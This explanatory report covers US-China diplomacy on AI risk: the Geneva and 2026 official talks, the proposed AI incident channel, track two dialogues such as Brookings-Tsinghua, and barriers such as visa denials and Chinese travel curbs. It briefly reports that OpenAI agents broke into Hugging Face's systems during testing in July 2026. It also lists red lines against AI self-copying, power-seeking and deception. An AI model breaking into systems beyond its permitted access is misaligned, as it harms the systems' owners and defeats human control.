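# Engaging China on AI risk and military AI: channels, obstacles and terms of agreement

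## Official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the world's leaders in artificial intelligence, have held government talks about its dangers on and off since November 2023. Under President Biden, they held only one dedicated session, in Geneva, and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. After a gap of about two years, a run of meetings under President Trump in 2026 set up a regular dialogue and a line for reporting serious AI incidents, neither of which limits what either country may build.

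Diplomats call official talks between governments track one, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials track two. Governments may use or disown the results of track two talks. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official, has spent seven years in a track two dialogue on AI and national security run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026), he said the dialogue is valuable because participants can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". In track 1.5 talks, private experts meet serving officials who attend in a personal capacity. China and the United States held the third round of one such dialogue in August 2026, according to Beijing Review's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026).

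### What the talks are about

"AI risk" covers several largely unrelated dangers, and much of the trouble in these talks comes from the two sides wanting to discuss different ones.

Misuse by non-state actors is the easiest topic to raise. A terrorist cell might use a capable model to help design a pathogen, or a criminal gang might use one to hack a bank or a power grid. Both governments would be victims, and neither has to admit to anything to discuss it. Edelman told the Brookings podcast that Chinese counterparts were among those who had called the intersection of AI and biology a real concern.

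Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to correct it or shut it down. The problem starts in a country's own laboratories, usually its best ones, so officials who discuss it soon end up describing how those laboratories work and how advanced their work is.

Military AI also creates a risk of accidents and escalation, even without terrorists or AI that disobeys its operators. A drone could misidentify a ship and fire, or software that analyzes sensor data could falsely report an attack and be believed by a commander who has only a few minutes to decide. The most serious cases involve nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the people, sensors, communications and computers a state uses to detect attacks and to decide on, order and prevent nuclear use. States can use AI at many points in that system well before the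 decision to launch, for instance to sort early-warning data.

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, where the two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to a May 2026 Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting a hotline for AI emergencies. They authorized talks for the following year.

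Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. The Americans arrived with a large delegation, technical staff and high hopes, while China sent diplomats. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned the conversation to export controls, the US limits on selling or renting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing sees those controls as an attempt to hold China back. The Biden administration never held a second session.

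Former American officials disagree about why. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings and worked on China in the Obama White House, blames poor preparation. On the Brookings podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", saying that each delegation came with its own idea of the agenda and of what the day should achieve. On this account, the remedy is ordinary diplomacy, in which officials agree on both before they meet.

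Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, blames the failure on Chinese unwillingness. If he is right, better staff work would have changed little. Comments by two other former Biden officials suggest the same. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in the most advanced AI, as they made out.

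Sullivan's account is milder than McGuire's. He believes Xi and Wang accepted the need for cooperation in principle and authorized it sincerely, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Chinese companies were busy putting AI into factories and services, and talk of losing control of a future system seemed abstract to them.

These explanations are more compatible than they first appear. A government that suspects a trap or sees no urgency will send diplomats with instructions to talk about chips. A well-prepared counterpart learns this weeks earlier and changes the agenda or postpones the meeting. Hass's account can therefore explain why the Americans were surprised, and McGuire's why they could gain so little from the talks. All the witnesses named here are American, which should lower confidence in any claim about what the Chinese delegation wanted.

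The 2026 talks partly test Hass's remedy. Officials had a summer to prepare, kept export controls off the agenda, and achieved some results, which supports Hass. But the American side also led with cyberattacks and misuse, in which China was already clearly interested, and by then Chinese leaders had new reasons of their own to worry. The remedy has not yet been shown to work on loss of control, the subject on which the Geneva talks made no progress.

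### A gap, then three summits

After Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes this pledge as the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI. News reports often describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

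Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue but found them uninterested. No official talks on AI safety took place in 2025, and a column in Jewish World Review later referred to a "two-year halt". Many in Washington regarded AI as a winner-take-all race, which gave them little reason to consult China. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

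In the spring of 2026, a new AI model changed minds, at least in the White House. The American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, which was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from public release. According to the Los Angeles Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of large American banks, learned how exposed they were, and began to argue inside the government for reviewing new models before release. Beijing was alarmed too. Before Trump's state visit in May, officials from both countries quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel.

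At the Beijing summit that month, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement the following week, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Bessent had already spoken of a "protocol" whose main purpose would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The summit also produced the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which has recurred since. In nuclear policy, strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to fear losing its ability to retaliate. The summit's phrase is much looser. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* traces it to the Chinese side and finds that it concerns politics and economics as much as the military balance.

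The first session on AI under Trump took place on Sunday, September 20, during trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a channel of communication, not a treaty, and Greer said that export controls were excluded. Li called the talks "not bad", but Beijing gave no immediate answer to the proposal. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the negotiators also discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue.

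Xi paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and China published the results as a list of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Under the seventh item, the two countries would establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November 2026, and open a bilateral channel for AI incidents. In a separate paragraph after the list, Xinhua added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

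American documents use different terms for the same dialogue. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its official name for all AI. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in these documents is therefore a dialogue about AI in general, although elsewhere the term usually means AI beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the English list from Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses "AI" throughout.

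Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. This matters because in ordinary speech "AI incident" covers a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese model, an American model that escapes its test environment and a military drone that fires by mistake, and a government would have different reasons to stay silent about each.

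The Americans also set limits on how far they would go. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a remark Stan (2026) presents alongside the announcement in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

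### The November round and the Miami summit

Bessent described the agenda for November in a speech in New York on November 10. Besides the alert channel, the Americans expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda came closer to addressing loss of control than anything the two governments had scheduled since Geneva. Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific economic summit, would advance the dialogue.

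A week later, the round of talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

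It is not publicly known whether the expert round promised in September for November took place. By early December, no report had emerged that officials had either held or canceled it. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have replaced it, or officials may have held an unannounced working session alongside the summit.

The next scheduled opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in December, at Trump's golf club near Miami, where Reuters expected Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two had agreed in September to meet there. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any outcome on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' own meeting than from the G20's joint text.

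### Who speaks for China

An American who wants to discuss AI with "China" can end up with any of several bodies, and they have different business.

China's foreign ministry provided the diplomats for the Geneva talks, and its spokesman confirmed the new dialogue in May 2026. By September, the commerce ministry was describing the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultation mechanism, and that follow-up work would remain under that mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads for China on trade with the United States, ranks above the commerce ministry in these talks.

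The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs, and neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry can commit it to anything. The promised memorandum on crisis communication is a matter for the two militaries.

The party also conducts its own diplomacy. On November 12 Liu Haixing, head of the International Department of its Central Committee, spoke at a political dialogue in Beijing with American party representatives, strategists and business people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports warm remarks about the relationship but does not mention AI. All these bodies ultimately answer to Xi, which is one reason talks on AI advanced at summits in 2026 but hardly at all between them.

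On the American side, too, the AI talks have moved from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury. This helps because Bessent and He Lifeng meet often, their teams know each other, and the two presidents pay attention to what they bring back. The Geneva talks had none of these advantages. Bessent made a proposal in Manhattan on a Sunday, and the two sides had agreed to it by the following Saturday.

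One less visible drawback is that the talks now depend on good trade relations. The tariff truce was due to end on November 10, and the September summit extended it by only two months, so a tariff dispute in early 2027 could also end the AI dialogue. Another is that the Chinese officials in the talks are responsible for getting export controls, which are currently off the agenda, back on it.

The larger difficulty is that finance and trade officials do not run nuclear forces or command drones. They are well placed to discuss criminals who attack banks with AI, but not nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The September announcements do not connect the military memorandum with AI. The mismatch showed on November 20, when Treasury Secretary Bessent announced in a CNBC interview that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in military decisions made with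 AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) bases its account of the agreement on that interview.

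## Unofficial channels: who meets and how a dialogue works

Americans and Chinese outside government had been discussing military uses of AI for four years when Biden and Xi approved official talks on AI in November 2023. Private donors pay for many of these unofficial meetings. Participants include retired generals, former officials and computer scientists, who can discuss weapons testing and nuclear command in detail.

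### The main dialogues

In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, Yaqi Li describes the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) as the most durable of these channels. It grew out of a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019, where Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the center. The two teams first met that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explained why in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams. Talk of an AI arms race was spreading in both capitals, and the two countries had almost no channel for discussing it. He also believed that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and spread outward, and that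 norms on AI might do the same.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, leads the American side. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China, the United States, Canada and elsewhere to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The participants usually issue a joint statement. The Shanghai session in July 2025 included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum convenes the series, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, is closely involved, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

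A third group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* named one participant, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, but no organizer or funder. The organizer was probably INHR, a non-governmental organization, though this is an inference from matching agendas and no participant has publicly confirmed it. The Thailand group planned to discuss AI and biological weapons next, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) records that INHR added biology to its AI dialogues that year, when hardly anyone else was discussing the subject with Chinese experts.

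| Dialogue | Convener and funder | Subject | Latest known meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua | The two institutes; Berggruen Institute and Minderoo Foundation | AI in national security | 14th round, by June 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum; private philanthropy | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Fifth session, London |
| Thailand series | Probably INHR; funder undisclosed | Testing and safety of military AI | Thailand, May 2024 |

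Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, has counted 12 unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries. Of the eight it knew of in spring 2024 that had taken place since 2022, only two dealt with the safety and governance of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

AI also comes up in dialogues with a wider agenda. Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences run one on law and governance. In October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing to discuss topics including semiconductors, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). The track 1.5 dialogue held in Beijing in August 2026 included Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Its agenda included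 AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### A round of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The rounds are private, but participants have described enough of them to piece together a typical one.

Each institute chooses its own team and tries to keep the same people coming back. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, told the Brookings webinar that the Chinese side has a pool of nearly 30 experts. Those who miss a round still contribute to the work, and the Chinese group holds its own meetings between rounds. The two teams meet in a third country, often alongside an event that many of them would attend anyway. The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024. During the pandemic they met by video, and Meserole thinks it helped a great deal that they had already got to know each other in person.

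In the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos before each meeting. Meserole thinks the memos on how AI systems fail were the most useful. If American officers believe that Chinese engineers do not know how unreliable these systems are, they will expect China to field them early and will be tempted to cut corners to keep up. A memo detailing the known failures removes that excuse for cutting corners.

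Much of the discussion is about invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, began with short hypothetical cases because they got people away from their prepared positions. She wrote each so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. The topics ranged from accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon to AI-enabled disinformation, and the first set included nuclear use, which she had feared would be too sensitive. The two sides take turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider said the differences between their choices showed what each side feared most. At later in-person meetings, mixed teams of Americans and Chinese played full war games.

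The Thailand series provides the best published example of what such an exercise can teach. In the scenario, a "Green-Land" weapon hits a "Blue-Land" aircraft and kills the pilot, and Green-Land insists that the algorithm was at fault. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the players quickly saw that nobody would believe this. A country could make the claim credible only if it had documented its safety testing beforehand and could show how it would investigate. The official said this persuaded Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, to get into detail. The group went on to draft standards for testing military AI, including what an investigation after an accident should cover and how the other country could trust that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed.

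The conversations can be uncomfortable. When that group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a weapon should be 75% safe. The Americans were appalled at a one-in-four chance of an accident, and he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether the toll was "One dead American?"

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams deliberately drafted slowly. They agreed at the start to keep the dialogue private, and they published nothing for a few years. Meserole also gave much credit to dinners and side conversations, which built the trust that the formal sessions relied on.

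The least documented step is how the results reach the two governments. The American members of the Thailand group met Pentagon officials from policy and technology offices before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. The former official said the usual method was to discuss the talks with old colleagues "over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese did something similar. The official also assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind, since a report sent through Chinese intelligence would travel faster. In the Brookings dialogue, Kahl and several others have held senior posts and know whom to call. Xiao said in the webinar that scholars should do preparatory work on questions that governments are not yet ready to discuss directly. How much governments take from these talks is disputed.

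### The glossary and the word anquan

The best-known product of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is a glossary of AI terms, which the two institutes published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. Participants had found early on that they were using the same words for different things. Shanahan described the same problem in the Thailand series, where the Americans took some time to realize that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. Even simple words caused trouble, as when the Chinese term for what Americans called a "system" was translated as "platform". The differences became clear only when both sides put their definitions on paper.

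Xiao and her colleagues were encouraged by the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognized nuclear powers, including China and the United States, published in 2022 after ten years of hard discussion. The AI teams set themselves an easier task: they compared definitions that agencies of the two governments had already published, rather than negotiating a shared definition of each term. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they discussed the first six terms in Munich, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction".

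An American officer can therefore use the shared glossary to look up what a Chinese counterpart probably means by "autonomy", but neither military has promised to use the term in any particular way. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, defends this approach. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025) quotes her as saying that the point is "understanding why we define things differently", because the differences show where the two sides disagree about the risks.

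The Chinese word *anquan* causes more confusion than any weapons term because it means both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety usually means preventing a system from causing harm by accident or by acting against its developers' wishes, while security means protecting something from an enemy. A Chinese speaker can use *anquan* for either or for both at once, and the translator has to choose. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, an English version of a Chinese think tank's paper, avoids the choice by printing both words with a slash.

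In Chinese regulation, *anquan* also covers control of what people may read. One government-backed safety benchmark tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals. American laboratories would treat this as a weapons issue, but the Chinese testers filed it under "content security", with gambling and pornography. An American who hears that China tests all its chatbots for *anquan* may picture tests for catastrophic risks, when most of the questions concern political content, discrimination and commercial violations. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally.

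Official translations offer a weak clue to what Beijing means by *anquan*. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. Concordia AI pointed out that the official English text used "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had used "security". American usage has shifted the other way. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute in June 2025, so American officials may now avoid the word.

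### Joint papers and scientists' statements

Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua teams have also written together about military AI. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher, divides a crisis caused by AI into four phases: a system fails or a government uses it provocatively, the system acts, people or equipment suffer the effects, and the injured state responds, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons that could also fail. Governments cannot guard against every such path at once, so Sisson suggests ranking them by probability multiplied by seriousness, by the number of foreseeable scenarios, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities.

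Kahl also proposes practical steps in the same paper. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises that involve drone swarms, and share their principles for testing AI, but not their code. They could require a person to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters at sea or in the air. Each could also promise never to turn AI against the other's nuclear command systems.

The two Chinese replies differ in focus. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua center engages with the technical scheme and improves on it. He wants strict human control in nuclear command and in choosing targets for lethal attack, but would let some surveillance and logistics systems eventually run on their own. He warns that in many systems said to be under human control, the person does little more than give formal approval. Xiao devotes most of her reply to politics. She describes a security dilemma, in which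 each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and counts American export controls among the causes. She says technical measures need some basic trust first. The paper contains no joint recommendations and is most useful as a record of which ideas members of each team are willing to discuss under their own names.

The computer scientists have gone further and signed common texts. Their first statement, from Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, called for coordinated global action on AI risks. In Beijing the following March, they named five red lines for AI systems: copying themselves autonomously, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. The Venice statement of September 2024 addressed what governments and companies should do. It called on countries to coordinate their domestic oversight of AI safety, and proposed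 safety frameworks for the most advanced models and global funding for safety research.

Some of those lines seemed remote in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, during testing. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS cites reports that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped contain the incident, and treats the incident as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on unexpected failures. The scientists had identified the danger early, but their statements do not bind any laboratory or provide a way to check whether a system has crossed a line. The signatures also do not show how widely other Chinese experts share these worries.

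### How organizers choose topics

The simplest method is to look for subjects on which both countries already say similar things at home. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. Researchers read the texts line by line in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or form of regulation discussed. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

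They rated the overlap as strong where nearly all the material agreed, moderate where it agreed in part, and weak where most of it diverged.

| Overlap | Risks | Forms of governance (selected) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; systems that nobody can explain | Testing models; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
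| Weak | Privacy | Liability; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power |

The two countries agree strongly on matters close to consumer protection, but less on the dangers that most concern the people in these dialogues. Both worried about AI that helps to make chemical or biological weapons, but the American texts discussed it far more, and a Chinese standards body included the subject in one draft and removed it from a later one. The American texts also discussed AI that copies itself or evades human control much more than the Chinese texts did.

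The study's picture of the American side soon went out of date because it relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The authors acknowledge this, and add that common ground on a subject does not prove that talking about it would be worthwhile. It may also matter that Saad Siddiqui, one of the two lead authors, works for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the scientists' dialogues and so has an interest in finding common ground.

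Siddiqui and colleagues' most useful advice is to assign different subjects to different groups. Governments should discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security and ways of keeping advanced models from non-state actors. Standards bodies can deal with reliability in commercial products. Track two dialogues should take up newer ideas, such as rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

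A topic can be important to both countries and still be unwise to discuss. Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two dangers in *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Participants might pass on knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, which the paper calls proliferation. They might also reveal, against their government's wishes, how advanced their own country's systems are. A topic is therefore low-risk if people can discuss it without using technical details or information about capabilities that is not already public. Regulation, red lines, published safety research and ways of keeping dangerous models from third countries all meet this test.

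Technical safety work is harder to sort, because a method that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. Training a model on human feedback makes it easier to steer, which helps military users as much as civilian ones. Guest and Williams therefore recommend areas that add little to a model's abilities, such as preventing accidents when many AI systems interact. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another helped cause a sudden plunge in American share prices.

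Even a careful speaker can reveal something. If an American keeps returning to AI-designed pathogens, Chinese listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory has seen a model design one. The safest conversations therefore draw on what everyone could have read beforehand, though the paper acknowledges that talks would often be more productive if participants could refer to unpublished results. It leaves open how much leakage a given safety benefit would justify, and it does not address ordinary espionage against participants.

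By 2026 most organizers had chosen to begin with misuse by criminals and terrorists. On the Brookings podcast, Edelman named cyberattacks and biological weapons as shared worries, and the Tsinghua CISS commentary proposes opening the official talks with the same two subjects. It also suggests a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference, reaches a similar view because Chinese regulators still concentrate on controlling content, which makes proposals about loss of control unlikely to get far. Xiao, however, writes that loss of control is already on the agenda of the unofficial dialogues. Because the experts in these dialogues do not speak for a government, they can take up a subject years before their officials will.

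## What hampers unofficial dialogue

Experts can prepare a subject for their governments only if they can meet, and since 2025 both governments have made meeting harder. American measures mostly affect Chinese visitors and institutes, while the newest Chinese measures affect China's own AI researchers.

### American visas, sanctions lists and Congress

In April 2026, border officers at Seattle's airport questioned about 20 Chinese scholars travelling to an academic conference and turned them away, although they had valid visas. The reasons remained unclear, according to NTD's *20 Chinese Scholars Denied US Entry at Seattle Airport* (2026). China's foreign ministry told its citizens to avoid the airport. In a Chinese state newspaper, Qi's *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges* (2026) accused the officers of "malicious questioning and harassment".

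The scholars may have been turned away for reasons other than their nationality. Caixin Global's *The Absurd Reality of Rejecting Foreign Scholars at the Border* (2026) mentions similar cases, including that of a French researcher whom officers turned away in March 2025. None of these accounts connects the Chinese group with AI. But anyone planning a meeting in the United States has to consider that a Chinese guest with a valid visa might not get past the airport.

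In March 2025 the Trump administration put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, on the Entity List. Companies need a license to supply American technology to an organization on that list, but Americans may still talk to its staff. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. The scientists in the dialogues still held their Shanghai session four months later.

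The best-documented damage came from a mistake by NeurIPS, a conference that draws tens of thousands of AI researchers each year. On March 23, 2026, the San Diego foundation that owns it published a handbook with a link to a broad US sanctions database. This seemed to bar Huawei, SenseTime, dozens of other Chinese organizations and anyone who had worked with them on a paper. The foundation reversed the rule four days later and apologized. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, covers only "Specially Designated Nationals" and their affiliates, because American law forbids providing services to them, including peer review and publishing.

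According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Computer Federation had by then withdrawn funding from scientists who wanted to attend and called for a boycott. Even after the apology, the association refused to count papers accepted by the 2026 conference when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier reviews said many colleagues would not submit papers, for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home.

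US-China collaboration in AI research peaked in 2019, according to Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analyzed 1.4 million publications and spoke to The Wire China. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said colleagues wonder "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". Some American scientists blame the legacy of the China Initiative, a program against economic espionage under the first Trump administration that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

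Congress has also made American academics more cautious about contact with China. In January 2025 the University of Michigan ended its joint institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University after the chairman of the House committee on China urged it to do so. A computer science professor at another public university told The Wire China that he is very careful with Chinese counterparts because he fears unwanted scrutiny, even though all his research is public. In May 2026 Semafor quoted Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, in support of official dialogue on AI, but such support does little to reassure academics worried about their own research ties.

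The effect of funding is harder to assess. In China Focus, Yaqi Li points out that private money let the Brookings and Tsinghua organizers run their dialogue independently of official relations. Private funding protects them from a change of president but leaves them dependent on a couple of donors. The clearest recent case of cutting off money to discourage contact came from the Chinese side, over NeurIPS.

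### Chinese travel approval and secrecy law

Beijing has tightened its control of AI researchers' travel in stages. Nover (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March that officials were warning leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States. The officials feared that technology would leak and that American authorities might detain someone for diplomatic leverage. Staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek began handing in their passports at about the same time, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

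By May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The same sources expected the restrictions to cover more people.

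A broader regulation took effect on September 15, 2026. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, highlighted Article 4, which covers what Chinese citizens do abroad. If the authorities decide that a citizen broke the law abroad in a way that endangers "national security and interests", they can bar that person from leaving China for six months to three years after they return. Chinese embassies can verify the violation. People who violate the rules on importing and exporting technology also risk an exit ban.

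Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses the "wide remit" of these curbs only from cases. A Chinese engineer at a meeting in Munich would therefore not know in advance whether describing how his company tests its models could get him into trouble. No case involving a participant in an AI dialogue has become public, but he might reasonably prefer to say nothing.

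Foreigners who travel to China also worry about being detained. A 2023 revision of China's counter-espionage law extended it beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. Min Zin, an American citizen who runs a think tank on Myanmar, disappeared on June 3, 2026, after going to a conference in Kunming. Nine days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he was in criminal detention, according to CNA's *China arrests US scholar of Myanmar on suspicion of spying* (2026). The US government says China is holding him improperly, which Beijing denies.

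Min Zin's case has nothing to do with AI, and his past as a student activist in Myanmar sets him apart from most people in track two, but his work was uncomfortably close to theirs. An acquaintance quoted in *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (Wu, 2026) said he had visited China several times before, and his think tank held regular exchanges with Chinese ones, yet he was still detained.

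Chinese companies have also become harder to meet. In July 2026 a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited China for the first time in seven years. It met officials, diplomats and think tank experts, but leading technology companies refused to meet it. Analysts quoted in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) saw the refusals as a sign that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy. The companies may also have refused without being told to, because the commission's report shapes American policy toward them and the delegates arrived just as Washington was accusing one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of improperly using Anthropic's models.

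Foreign organizers are therefore left with a handful of Chinese partners, mainly Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Beijing Academy. Some individuals also appear repeatedly. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua center, for example, has replied to American proposals on military AI, worked on the center's account of the dialogue and written separately about who should take part. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much these repeat appearances depend on official permission and how much on experience, foreign contacts and good English. Either way, an American who hears the same view from three Chinese experts may be hearing from one small group.

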